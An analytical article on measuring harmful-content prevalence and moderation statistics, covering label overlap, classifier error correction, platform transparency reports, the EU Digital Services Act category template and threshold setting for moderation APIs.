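Prevalence by items is the share of posts that are harmful, while prevalence by views is the share of views that go to harmful posts. On a site where 1% of posts are hateful, the share of hateful views could be much lower if moderators remove most of those posts quickly, or much higher if a few go viral.

Facebook (2019) measures prevalence by views. It samples the content people see and labels it to estimate how much breaks the rules. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Facebook compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The method suits questions about exposure, but measuring how much abuse users write requires prevalence by items.

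Both measures differ from a count of enforcement actions, such as the number of posts a company removed. Meta's *Content actioned* gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Removing them adds 10 million to the count, even if hardly anyone saw them. The count also depends on what the company treats as one item. Meta counts a removed post with four photos as five pieces of content on Facebook but as one on Instagram.

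Enforcement counts can also fall while a harm stays as common as before. In 2025, Meta rewrote its hate policy to allow some posts it had banned, and cut back on looking for violations that nobody had reported. The number of posts it acted on for hateful conduct then fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Hate on the platform could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Facebook (2021) calls prevalence its most important metric because it includes violations that moderators missed.

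Prevalence is hard to measure for rare harms. In 2021, about 5 in every 10,000 views on Facebook were of hate speech. A random sample of 10,000 views would contain about five, but could easily contain two or eight by chance. Reducing the margin of error to a tenth of the figure would take a sample of about 770,000 views. The problem is worse for the most severe harms, such as terrorist propaganda. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (2019) explains that the samples often contained too few violations for a reliable estimate, and sometimes none.

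### One sample, two figures for hate

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 posts and find 30 that are only harassment, 10 that are only hate and 20 that are both. In total, 60 posts (6%) break a rule.

| Counting rule | Harassment | Hate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every label | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| One label per post, hate takes precedence | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| One label per post, harassment takes precedence | 5% | 1% | 6% |

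Counting every label gives the right figure for each category but not the total, because a post can have more than one label. If 5% of posts fall in one category and 3% in another, a reader can conclude only that between 5% and 8% of posts break at least one of the two rules.

When each post gets only one label, the category counts add up to the correct total, but one of them is too low. If harassment takes precedence over hate, posts that fit both categories count only as harassment, and the published figure for hate leaves out two-thirds of the hateful posts.

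The difference can be much greater when prevalence is measured by views. Suppose the 1,000 posts have 100,000 views. The 40 posts that break only one rule get 50 views each, and the 20 that break both get 400 each. Hateful posts then account for 8,500 views, or 8.5%. If harassment takes precedence, only the 10 purely hateful posts count as hate, and the figure falls to 0.5%. The precedence rule reduces the figure by a factor of 17, compared with a factor of three when counting posts.

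A precedence rule can also create a false trend. Suppose that in the next quarter, 20 of the 30 posts that would have been purely harassing also attack the target's religion, and nothing else changes. There are still 50 harassing posts. But if hate takes precedence, the published figure for harassment falls from 3% to 1%, and a reader might conclude that the company had reduced harassment.

A company can avoid these problems by counting every label and publishing both the category figures and the share of posts that break at least one rule. The overall flag in OpenAI's moderation API makes that share easy to calculate.

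### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Classifier errors distort prevalence figures even when every item has exactly one correct category. Suppose every violation on a site is either hate or harassment, and a classifier mislabels 30% of each as the other. If 25 of every 100 violations are hate and 75 are harassment, the classifier will, on average, label 17.5 of the hate violations correctly and mislabel 22.5 of the harassment violations as hate. Hate will then appear to make up 40% of violations instead of 25%. The error rate is the same in both directions, but there is three times as much harassment to mislabel, so the errors don't cancel out.

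If p is the true share of hate and q is the observed share, then:

q = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − 0.3) / 0.4

An observed share of 40% gives (0.4 − 0.3)/0.4, or 25%, which matches the true share. The first equation also shows that the classifier hides most of any change in the true share. If the true share rises by 10 points, from 25% to 35%, the observed share rises by only four, from 40% to 44%.

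The correction divides by 0.4, which multiplies any error in q by 2.5, including sampling error. If the classifier labels 40% of a random sample of 1,000 violations as hate, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way. After the correction, the estimate is 25% with a margin of about 7.6 points. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so getting the margin back to 3 points would take 6,250 violations.

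More generally, if the classifier reads a share e of each category as the other, the correction multiplies sampling error by 1/(1 − 2e):

| Share of each category read as the other | Multiplier for sampling error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 1.67 |
| 30% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 5 |
| 45% | 10 |

At 50%, the formula divides by zero. The classifier then labels half of the violations as hate whatever the true share is, so its labels contain no information about that share.

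With more than two categories, the error rates form a confusion matrix, M. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the classifier gives label i to an item that really belongs to category j. If p and q are now the lists of true and observed shares, then:

q = Mp, so p = M⁻¹q

The correction becomes unstable when two columns of M are nearly the same, meaning the classifier gives two categories almost the same mix of labels. Many different true shares would then produce almost the same observed shares, so a small change in the sample can lead to a very different estimate.

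Suppose a classifier always recognises self-harm but labels 45% of hate as harassment and 45% of harassment as hate. It labels 21% of violations as hate, 19% as harassment and 60% as self-harm. Correcting for these errors gives 30% for hate and 10% for harassment. If it had labelled 19% as hate and 21% as harassment, the correction would have given 10% and 30%. The combined share is 40% either way, so a company in this position could reliably publish one figure for both categories but not a figure for each.

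The correction also depends on the error rates, which engineers have to estimate from a sample labelled by people. In the example with two categories, an observed share of 40% gives a true share of 25% if the error rate is 30%, but 30% if the error rate is 25%, and about 17% if it is 35%. Sometimes the result is impossible. With an error rate of 30%, an observed share of 28% would imply that −5% of violations are hate, so either the sample was unusual or the assumed error rates are wrong. Rates from an old sample may no longer apply if people have started posting different kinds of abuse. If the people who labelled the sample disagreed about where hate ends and harassment begins, the corrected figure will only reflect whichever boundary their labels happened to follow.

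Overlapping categories need a different version, because M assumes that each item has one true category. Engineers can treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question. If r is the classifier's recall for hate and f is the share of other content that it wrongly flags as hate, then:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Here p and q are shares of all content, including safe content. For rare harms, most of the uncertainty comes from f. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and flags 3.37% of posts as hateful. The true prevalence is 3% if the classifier wrongly flags 1% of non-hateful posts, but about 1.8% if it wrongly flags 2% of them.

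Human reviewers make mistakes too, and published margins of error may not account for those mistakes. YouTube reports its Violative View Rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, with a 95% confidence interval. It warns that the interval doesn't account for the quality of reviewers' decisions, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published range, though YouTube checks its reviewers regularly.

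### How companies count content that breaks several rules

The large video and social media platforms have different rules for content with several violations:

| Company | Figure | Treatment of several violations |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Content acted on | One primary violation, usually the most severe |
| Meta | Prevalence by views | No rule in Facebook's 2019 explanation |
| YouTube | Removed videos | One reason, usually the most severe violation |
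| YouTube | Violative View Rate | No rule needed, since there is only one total |
| TikTok | Removed videos | Every violation counts |
| Anthropic | Banned accounts | No rule given and no breakdown by harm |

Meta typically attributes an action to the most severe standard that the content violates, and otherwise asks the reviewer to choose the main reason. YouTube's reviewers also choose the most severe violation. If several are severe, they pick the one that is most obvious or best indicates what the uploader intended. Neither explanation ranks the policies by severity, so a reader can't tell whether a video that threatens a religious group is counted as hate or violence. Because both rules favor more severe categories, figures for less severe ones, such as bullying, are probably too low.

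TikTok can count the same video in several policy categories, according to its *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2020) and *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2023). As a result, the shares of removed videos in five categories added up to 115.7% in the third quarter of 2025, based on the figures in Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Misinformation accounted for 32.9% and edited or AI-generated media for 34.4%, and one video could be both.

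If TikTok and YouTube removed the same videos, TikTok would therefore tend to report larger shares for most categories. The platforms also define harassment differently, but even if their definitions matched, comparing these shares wouldn't reliably show which platform has more of it.

When a company doesn't say whether an item can count in more than one category, the sum of the categories' shares offers a clue. A sum well above 100% means that some items count more than once. YouTube's shares for comment removals in the third quarter of 2023 add up to 100%, which is consistent with its use of a single removal reason for each video. Automattic states no rule, but the shares in a table of 105 user notices that it published to meet EU reporting requirements also add up to 100%, apart from rounding. A sum of 100% doesn't prove that each item has only one label, because a company could record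 several labels per item and then report each category as a share of all labels.

It is less clear how Meta counts overlaps in its prevalence figures. The rule about primary violations applies to content that Meta acts on, and Facebook's 2019 explanation of prevalence doesn't mention content with several violations. Overlaps affect any total across categories. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and adult nudity and sexual activity 0.07% to 0.08%. If each view has at most one violation, the two categories total 0.27% to 0.29%. If a view can count in both, the total could be as low as 0.20%.

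Overlapping categories don't distort YouTube's Violative View Rate, because reviewers decide only whether a video breaks any of the rules. For the same reason, the rate can't show which harms people saw. It also leaves out spam, so it doesn't cover everything YouTube prohibits.

AI companies publish less about how common each harm is. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, without a breakdown by type of harm. Overlap can't inflate this total if Anthropic counts each account once, but the total doesn't show whether most bans were for fraud, hacking or something else.

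Anthropic divides its reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects reports of child abuse material, into groups. It lists 12,614 reports from matching known images, 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones and 193 others. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the stated total of 15,079. Overlap would have made the parts add up to more than the total. Some reports may belong to a group that Anthropic doesn't list, or the figures may come from different counts.

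Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) presents selected cases of misuse from the preceding months. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists the report's seven harm areas, which include cyber operations, surveillance, and scams and fraud. A group that hacks phones to spy on dissidents would fit both cyber operations and surveillance. This overlap matters little in case studies, because each one can describe everything the group did. But the number of cases in each area is an unreliable measure of how common that kind of misuse is, because Anthropic chose which cases to present.

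### When a category changes between reports

Figures from different years are comparable only if the category covers the same content throughout. YouTube's record of changes to its reports shows that it has changed what its categories cover more than once. Until early 2023, YouTube counted channels that it removed for misinformation under spam. It then gave misinformation its own category and moved impersonation into it. In the second quarter of 2025, it moved some removals for deceptive practices from misinformation back to spam. A chart of channels removed for spam could therefore fall in 2023 and rise in 2025 without any change in what people uploaded or what YouTube removed.

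In the second quarter of 2025, YouTube also began counting each removed channel only once, even if the channel had several violations. This would tend to lower the figures, while the move from misinformation would raise the spam figure. Because both changes took effect in the same quarter, the published totals don't show how large either effect was.

Companies can limit this distortion by revising their old figures. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that in 2020 the company stopped treating "cruel and insensitive" content as hate speech and adjusted its enforcement figures for the previous three quarters to match. Anyone who compared the new figures with a saved copy of the old ones could have mistaken the change in definition for a fall in hate speech. Meta also found that some content it had recorded as violent and graphic in 2020 violated its policy on suicide and self-injury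 instead, and moved it to that category. Images of self-harm can fit both descriptions, which makes such corrections likely.

Outsiders can sometimes make figures from before and after a category change comparable, depending on how the company counted before the change. Suppose the company in the earlier example merges hate and harassment into one category called "abuse", which covers 6% of posts. If it previously gave each post one label, a reader can add the old figures and get the same 6%. If it counted every label, the old figures count posts with both labels twice and add up to 8%, so abuse appears to have fallen by a quarter. When a company splits a category, the old total doesn't show how much belonged to each part under either counting rule, so someone has to relabel the old content.

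A series can also break when the written definition stays the same but reviewers apply it differently. Meta has reported several examples:

- In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), the company attributed a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to better training for the people who label the samples. It said that the platform didn't contain more of this content.
- In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it gave changes in training and review procedures as the main reason for increases in nudity, violent content and, on Facebook, bullying.
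- In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it gave the same reason for a rise in nudity and sexual activity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%.

The Instagram increase is about half the original figure, but only three or four different decisions per 10,000 views would be enough to produce it. When a harm is this rare, a small change in reviewers' habits can look like a large change in what people see.

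Meta also announced in March 2026 that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. In the next enforcement report, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributed this to real-world events, which is plausible, since a war or a terrorist attack would affect both platforms. A new way of labelling the samples could also raise both figures, and the percentages alone aren't enough to rule that out.

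The cause of a change in these figures is sometimes unclear. TikTok classified 32.9% of removed videos as misinformation in the third quarter of 2025 but only 1.6% in the fourth, according to figures in the Dhaka Tribune. The share classified as edited and AI-generated media fell from 34.4% to 1.8%. Users are unlikely to have changed their behaviour that much in three months. TikTok may have changed its categories or the way it assigns them, or the two news reports may have used figures that aren't comparable.

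Anthropic's figures for banned accounts have a similar problem. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and in August 2025 it reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Both times, it described them as bans for violating its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with its models. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, which it described as also including violations of its terms of service and of its policy on where people may use its products. Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of bans, or only described the same count more fully. Either way, someone who used Claude from an unsupported country could be in the same total as someone who used it for fraud. The wider description was already in place before the rise to 11.4 million, so it doesn't explain that increase.

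Anthropic also changed the unit of its child-safety figures. The company reported 613 "pieces of content" to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 15,079 "reports" in the first half of 2026. One report can cover several pieces of content, and the later figure includes images that the new classifier found, so dividing one number by the other doesn't give a meaningful growth rate.

As with a replacement for Perspective, the most reliable way to handle a break is to measure the same period by both methods. When Meta changed how it calculated its proactive rate in late 2022, it published the figures for two quarters under the old and new methods. The proactive rate is the share of the violating content Meta acts on that it found before users reported it. A company that redefines hate could have reviewers label one quarter's sample under both definitions.

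## What happened when the EU made platforms report under one list of categories?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on illegal and harmful content online. It makes platforms disclose individual moderation decisions in a public database and publish totals in periodic reports. Until mid-2025, platforms used their own categories in the reports. The EU then introduced one list for every platform and aligned the database with it.

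### Single decisions and totals

A platform that removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which anyone can search and download. The Commission, the EU's executive body, launched the database in September 2023. In August 2026, the Commission counted 3.71 billion statements from 365 platforms over the previous six months. The most common category was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which shows only that a platform enforced one of its own rules.

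The database doesn't include the moderated content. Someone who reads that a platform removed a video for "cyber violence" can't watch the video to check whether the category fits.

The periodic reports contain totals. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, most providers must publish one at least once a year. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must publish one every six months.

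Instagram's early reports show why the EU wanted a common format. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found that the policy categories in the first report left 71.4 million of 76.3 million removals unaccounted for. The second report added a row for spam, with 29.6 million removals, or 80% of the total. Much of the unexplained content in the first report may also have been spam, but readers had no way to tell. By the fourth report, a single row for restricted goods and services had replaced the separate rows for drugs and firearms, so readers could no longer follow either one.

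### Seventeen categories

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the common template. Platforms had to collect data for it from July 1, 2025, and the largest ones published their first reports under it in early 2026. Of its 17 main categories, 14 name a kind of harm, such as "Violence", "Self-harm", "Scams and/or fraud" or "Animal welfare". The other three are residual, and each applies to only one kind of case:

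| Residual category | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Other violation of provider's terms and conditions | Actions that a platform takes on its own initiative under its own rules |
| Type of illegal content not specified by the public authority | Orders from national authorities |
| Type of alleged illegal content not specified by the notifier | Notices from users and organisations |

The database offers only 16 of these categories because it leaves out the one for orders. According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical documentation for the database, a platform must choose one category for each statement. It can also add a second category and any number of keywords, such as "Phishing" or "Suicide".

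The same keywords serve as sub-categories in the reports, where platforms can't skip them because the sub-category totals must add up to the main category's total. A report should therefore show how much of a platform's "other violation" total was nudity, even though a statement in the database might not mention nudity.

Under the template, platforms must not count an action twice. If several categories apply, they must choose the one that best covers the grounds for the decision, with specific categories taking precedence over generic ones. Meta and YouTube favour the most severe violation in their voluntary reports, so a post could count as one harm in a company's voluntary report and another in its EU report.

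The largest platforms must also describe how much violating content users saw, for example as a share of all views. Under the instructions, they report this in a text field and don't have to break it down by category, so the template standardises counts of enforcement actions much more than prevalence.

### Where the categories overlap

Most of the categories have a name but no definition. Incitement to violence or hatred appears under four of them: "Cyber violence", "Cyber violence against women", "Illegal or harmful speech" and "Violence". The Commission says that a post inciting violence against women, for example, belongs under "Cyber violence against women" because that category is more specific than the one for hate speech.

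The rule is less helpful when neither category is narrower than the other. Suppose the colleague who wrote "People of your religion deserve a beating" had sent it to the woman on a social network. If the message counts as incitement, hate speech takes precedence over "General calls or incitement to violence and/or hatred". But the message could also be cyber harassment, which is more specific than hate speech about what the sender did but less specific about why he did it. The template also has a sub-category called "Cyber harassment against women", with no indication of whether it covers all harassment of women or only harassment that targets them as women.

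Platforms may also split some sub-categories. Doxing, the publication of someone's private details, normally counts as cyber harassment, but a platform can report it separately. In the Commission's example, a platform reports 3 cases of cyber harassment and 7 of doxing. Another platform with the same cases could report 10 of cyber harassment. Both would report the same total for the main category, "Cyber violence", so main categories are safer to compare across platforms than sub-categories.

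The clearest duplication involves "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that this residual category has sub-categories that repeat the content of other categories:

| Sub-category of "Other violation" | Similar sub-category elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Age-specific restrictions | Age-specific restrictions concerning minors (Protection of minors) |
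| Goods/services not permitted to be offered on the platform | Prohibited or restricted products (Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products) |
| Nudity; Adult sexual material | Non-consensual sharing of intimate material (Cyber violence) |

The first two pairs are near duplicates. The third is a weaker match, because most of the nudity that platforms remove may be consensual. No other category lists consensual adult nudity, so it belongs under "Other violation".

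The template's instructions say that platforms may use the residual category, "Other violation", only for content that fits none of the 14 harm categories. Bullying, for example, must go under "Cyber violence" even if the platform removed it for breaking its own rules. This contradicts Ranucci and colleagues, who argue that a platform has no rule for choosing between "Other violation" and a specific category, since anything its terms prohibit is also a violation of those terms. *API and Schema* lists the database's categories without repeating the rule, so a team that works only from that page could miss it.

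If platforms applied the rule strictly, some of the residual category's sub-categories would be almost empty. Most age restrictions concern minors, so they would go under "Protection of minors", leaving little for "Age-specific restrictions". Kidnapping had the same problem under Criminal Planning, the residual category in Meta's first Llama Guard scheme.

The 2025 changes also moved content into the residual category. The Commission removed the database's "Pornography or sexualized content" category without naming a replacement, and changed "Scope of platform service" to "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". If a platform follows the new list and removes the same amount of adult content as before, its "other" total will rise.

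Researchers who want to measure this effect will need the statements from before July 2025. The Commission's policy is to keep daily files on the download page for 540 days, so the last of the files with those statements are due to be removed from the page in late December 2026.

### What the 99.8% figure measures

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements that platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. Platforms gave their own terms as the ground for their decision in 99.8% of the statements and the law in the other 0.2%.

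Ranucci and colleagues treat this as the share of statements in the residual category, but the ground and the category are separate fields. A platform that removes a bullying video under its own rules should enter "incompatible with terms and conditions" as the ground and "Cyber violence" as the category. The Commission's sample statement similarly combines a violation of terms with "Cyber violence against women".

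The dates also rule out their reading. Kaushal and colleagues collected their data in 2023, and the residual category didn't get its current name and role until July 2025. The figure shows that platforms almost always enforce their own rules instead of the law. It doesn't show how many decisions they leave without a specific category.

It also doesn't show that 99.8% of the content was legal. A death threat can break both the law and a platform's rules, but the ground field accepts only one answer. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that LinkedIn and Pinterest report such content as a violation of their terms. An optional field lets platforms mark it as illegal too, but of the eight platforms studied, only Snapchat used that field systematically, marking 28.9% of its terms violations as also illegal.

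Kaushal and colleagues suggest that platforms may be avoiding responsibility for interpreting the law. That is plausible, but the form also reduces two overlapping grounds to one, and platforms have settled on the ground that doesn't require them to declare anything illegal.

### Do platforms' rules fit the categories?

Ranucci and colleagues tested how well the categories match the rules platforms enforce. They collected 447 English policy documents from 31 of the largest services in the EU and divided them into passages of up to 8,000 characters. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, the official categories and sub-categories and 20 examples. The model labeled each passage with any applicable categories and quoted the supporting text.

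Of the model's 6,225 assignments, 1,330 (21.4%) were to "Other violation", more than to any other category, followed by intellectual property (753) and unsafe products (708). Of the 14 harm categories, "Cyber violence against women" had the fewest assignments, 19, and in 18 of those cases the model also assigned "Cyber violence". Platforms' rules usually don't mention gender, so the narrower category rarely matches a rule's wording, though it may match many of the decisions made under that rule.

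The results also varied by type of service. The paper's abstract and table give different percentages, but the table is consistent with the published counts. In the table, unsafe products made up 20.5% of the harm categories assigned to e-commerce sites and 0.4% of those assigned to adult sites. Harm to civic discourse or elections made up 15.6% for Meta's services and didn't appear for adult sites, Booking.com or Wikipedia. Wikipedia's nine documents matched only two of the 14 harm categories.

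These differences make sense, since a shop and an encyclopedia need different rules. A common list can still be useful, because a platform can report zero for a harm it doesn't have. But many of the platforms' rules don't concern a harm, such as those on advertising formats, seller verification and who may open an account. The list has no specific category for enforcing most of these, which is a more serious problem.

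The model's counts are much weaker evidence than the wording of the categories. One of the researchers, who had no legal training, labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers. Measured against those labels, the model's recall for the 14 harm categories was 0.425 and its precision was 0.298, which implies that the researcher agreed with about 17 of the model's 57 assignments. For "Other violation", precision was 0.12, or about 3 in 26.

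If that precision held for all the documents, only about 160 of the 1,330 residual assignments would be correct, and "Other violation" might no longer be the largest category. The sample is too small and too selective for a proper correction. Only one researcher annotated it, so agreement between annotators can't be measured, and the low precision could come from errors by the model or the researcher, or from unclear categories.

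Ranucci and colleagues also count how often the model assigned two categories to the same passage. It added "Other violation" to 352 of the 587 passages it labelled as about scams. They see this as a sign of overlap, but a passage of 8,000 characters is well over a thousand words of English, enough for several unrelated rules. A passage that prohibits phishing in one paragraph and nudity in the next should get two categories even if the categories' definitions have nothing in common. Splitting the documents into individual rules would have made this a better test of overlap.

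### The database and the reports disagree

The database and the reports should describe the same decisions, so their totals should roughly match. Trujillo and colleagues checked this for eight social media platforms, using 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 and the first reports under the new template. They compared how many actions each platform took on its own initiative for violations of its terms:

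| Platform | Database (millions) | Report (millions) | Report divided by database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.9 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.1 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.1 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 29 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 | About 180 |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 | 48.25 | 1.0 |
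| X | None | 20.87 | – |

Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest have similar totals in the database and in their own reports. YouTube's database entries cover almost all the actions it reported on ads, but less than 1% of those it reported on user content. Comparing YouTube with TikTok in the database would therefore mostly mean comparing YouTube's ads with TikTok's videos.

Snapchat's counts of actions that followed a notice of illegal content didn't match either. It submitted about 1.76 million statements for such actions to the database but counted only 2,961 in its report. The mismatch may have arisen because Snapchat treated ordinary user complaints as formal notices in the database but counted the resulting actions as its own initiative in the report. Even if all 1.76 million were reclassified that way, the database would contain only about 2.45 million own-initiative actions, compared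 with 19.79 million in the report.

The study gives no basis for attributing these gaps to overlapping categories. The totals cover all categories together, so moving an action from "Violence" to "Cyber violence" wouldn't change them. A platform could inflate its reported total by breaking the rule against double counting, but only 15 main categories apply to these actions, so even counting every action under all 15 would not explain YouTube's roughly 180-fold gap. Double counting could in theory explain TikTok's smaller gap, but nothing in the study suggests it does.

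Trujillo and colleagues say they can't identify the causes from their data. The possibilities they list are reporting errors and differences in counting methods, time periods and readings of the law. YouTube's figures seem to point towards separate reporting systems within the company. Its ads and user content come under the same law and list of categories, but only the figures for ads match.

### Has comparison become easier?

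The European Commission wrote in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that people could now "easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms" in areas such as cyber violence and scams. It also expected the shared categories to make the reports easier to check against the database.

The new reports use a standard, machine-readable format, so Trujillo and colleagues could compare the two sources by computer. They still had to repair some files by hand. TikTok, for example, labeled some languages with country codes, such as Ireland's code for Irish.

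Comparing platforms is still difficult. The database is unsuitable for comparing user content on YouTube or X with that on other platforms, because most or all of YouTube's and X's own-initiative actions are missing. The reports are more complete, but two platforms that report the same number of "cyber violence" actions may have counted different kinds of content in that category. Neither the announcement nor the study by Trujillo and colleagues tests whether platforms would choose the same category for the same post.

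Other figures in the reports are also hard to compare. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for its automated moderation of user content and 0.9996 for ads. Taken literally, the first figure means YouTube's systems missed 99.85% of the violations they should have caught, even though their reported precision was 0.86. YouTube may have calculated recall differently for the two kinds of content, even though it reported both under the same column heading.

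The new format fixes some of the faults in Instagram's early reports. The sub-categories must add up, and a company can no longer merge two main categories when it likes. These changes help anyone following one platform over time, provided that the platform keeps sorting content in the same way.

### Why so many decisions end up as "other"

Platforms could be overusing "Other violation" because it is the easiest choice, or because the list has no better category for some decisions. Ranucci and colleagues think the design of the list is at least part of the cause, because GPT-4.1, which faces no legal risk or compliance costs, also chose that category more than any other. This isn't strong evidence, since their annotator rarely agreed with those choices. The model also classified rules, whereas platforms classify decisions, and a single rule against spam can produce millions of decisions.

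The kinds of services in the database offer better support for their view. In the sample that Kaushal and colleagues studied, Google Shopping submitted 52% of all statements, and the violation of its terms that it cited most often was a promotional overlay on a product image. A picture of a kettle with "20% off" across it breaks Google's rules but doesn't clearly fit any of the 14 harms. If shopping sites still submit most of the statements, "Other violation" could top the list even if every platform followed the instructions. The second and third most common categories in August 2026, unsafe products and consumer information, also suggest that shopping sites heavily influence the totals.

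A large total in "Other violation" may also be correct for adult content. In the same sample, Pinterest gave adult content as the reason for 87% of its terms violations, and most of those decisions would belong in "Other violation" under the current list.

Snapchat is harder to explain this way. Trujillo and colleagues found that it put 93% of its statements in the residual category, and it was the only one of the eight platforms they criticised for overusing that category. All eight use the same list, so the list's design can't be the whole explanation. The template allows the residual category only for actions that a platform takes on its own initiative under its terms, and only 28% of Snapchat's statements concerned such actions. At least 65% of its statements therefore seem to break the template's instructions.

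Even here, the list may be part of the cause. If a user reports a photo as illegal, Snapchat may find that it is legal but remove it for nudity. The only category that lists nudity is "Other violation", which the template reserves for actions that didn't start with a notice, so no category is clearly correct. But this can explain only some of Snapchat's statements, unless nearly everything its users report is nudity or something else with no clear category.

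Platforms also give little detail in places where overlapping categories can't be the reason. Kaushal and colleagues found that Facebook cited "sections 3.2 of our terms of service" as the contractual ground for all its terms violations. Google Shopping used one standard text to describe the facts in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok did so in 98.5%. These were free-text fields, so the companies could have been specific, but they used templates, probably because that was cheaper and legally safer.

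The list and the platforms' incentives therefore seem to cause different parts of the problem. The list puts adult content and commercial rules under "other", and the incentives lead platforms to add little information about what "other" means. Platforms would still add little information under a better list unless they also had to fill in more fields.

Ranucci and colleagues propose making the optional fields mandatory, making the sub-categories more distinct and adding some categories for particular types of service. They also propose a mandatory field for the kind of rule broken, such as harm-based, commercial or procedural. A platform could then record the kettle picture as a commercial violation without having to choose a harm.

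Making sub-categories mandatory in the database should be the easiest change, because platforms already need them for their reports. The reports can also help show which cause matters more on each platform. If most of a platform's "other violation" total is in the rows for nudity and adult material, the list is the more likely cause. If most of it is in the last row, "Not captured by any other sub-category", the descriptions that platforms must add there should show whether they lacked a suitable category or ignored one.

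## How do category boundaries change what happens to content and accounts?

A category affects a message's author once a company attaches an action to that category, such as a block or a suspension. To turn a moderation API's scores into actions, a company needs a threshold for each category and a rule for messages that exceed more than one threshold.

### Setting a threshold for each category

Suppose a score s is the probability that a message belongs in a category. Let M be the harm of missing a true case and W the harm of flagging a message wrongly. Flagging is the better choice if sM is greater than (1 − s)W, so the threshold should be:

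t = W / (W + M)

If missing a threat is nine times as bad as holding back a harmless message, the threshold for threats should be 0.1. If the two mistakes are equally bad for insults, the threshold there should be 0.5.

This works only if the scores behave like probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the company calibrated its scores to reflect the likelihood that content matches a category. On data like OpenAI's, about half the messages that score 0.5 for threats should therefore be threats. On a site where threats are much rarer, the share would probably be lower.

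When categories overlap, their thresholds can decide which label a message gets. Suppose a company flags messages for hate at scores above 0.3 and for harassment at scores above 0.7. A message that scores 0.4 for hate and 0.6 for harassment gets flagged only as hate, even though its harassment score is higher.

OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies instead of blocking automatically. One reason is that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the API, and warns that custom policies based on the scores may need recalibration. Without recalibration, a company that suspends users for hate scores above 0.9 could start suspending more people after an upgrade, even if neither its policy nor its users had changed.

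A company could recalibrate its thresholds by rescoring the same set of labelled messages after each upgrade. The set should include messages that fit two categories, since an upgrade could move them from one category to the other without changing how many messages the API flags overall.

### Combining the flags

The simplest rule is to act on a message if the API flags it in any category. The number of false alarms depends on how much the categories' errors overlap. Suppose each of 13 categories wrongly flags 0.5% of benign messages. If they all flag the same messages, the company wrongly acts on 0.5% of benign messages. If their errors are independent, it wrongly acts on 1 − 0.995¹³, or about 6.3%. On a site with a million benign messages a day, that would be 5,000 mistakes a day in the first case and about 63,000 in the second.

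OpenAI's API probably falls somewhere between these extremes. A joke that the model mistakes for threatening harassment will often look like ordinary harassment too, so the overlap between the two categories keeps the total down. Overlap has the opposite effect if the company acts only when at least two categories are flagged:

| Rule | Categories wrongly flag the same messages | Errors are independent |
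|---|---|---|
| Act on any flag | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| Act on two or more flags | 0.5% | 0.2% |

A second flag is good evidence of harm only if the two categories tend to be wrongly applied to different messages. A rule that requires two flags also lets through serious messages that fit just one category.

The order of the rules also affects what users are told. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a guide to using OpenAI's service with NVIDIA's chatbot software, gives an example in which the chatbot first refuses to respond if OpenAI has flagged anything. Otherwise, it checks whether the violence score is above 0.5 and, if so, tells the user that it can't engage in violent content. A user whose message OpenAI flagged for violence therefore gets only the general refusal.

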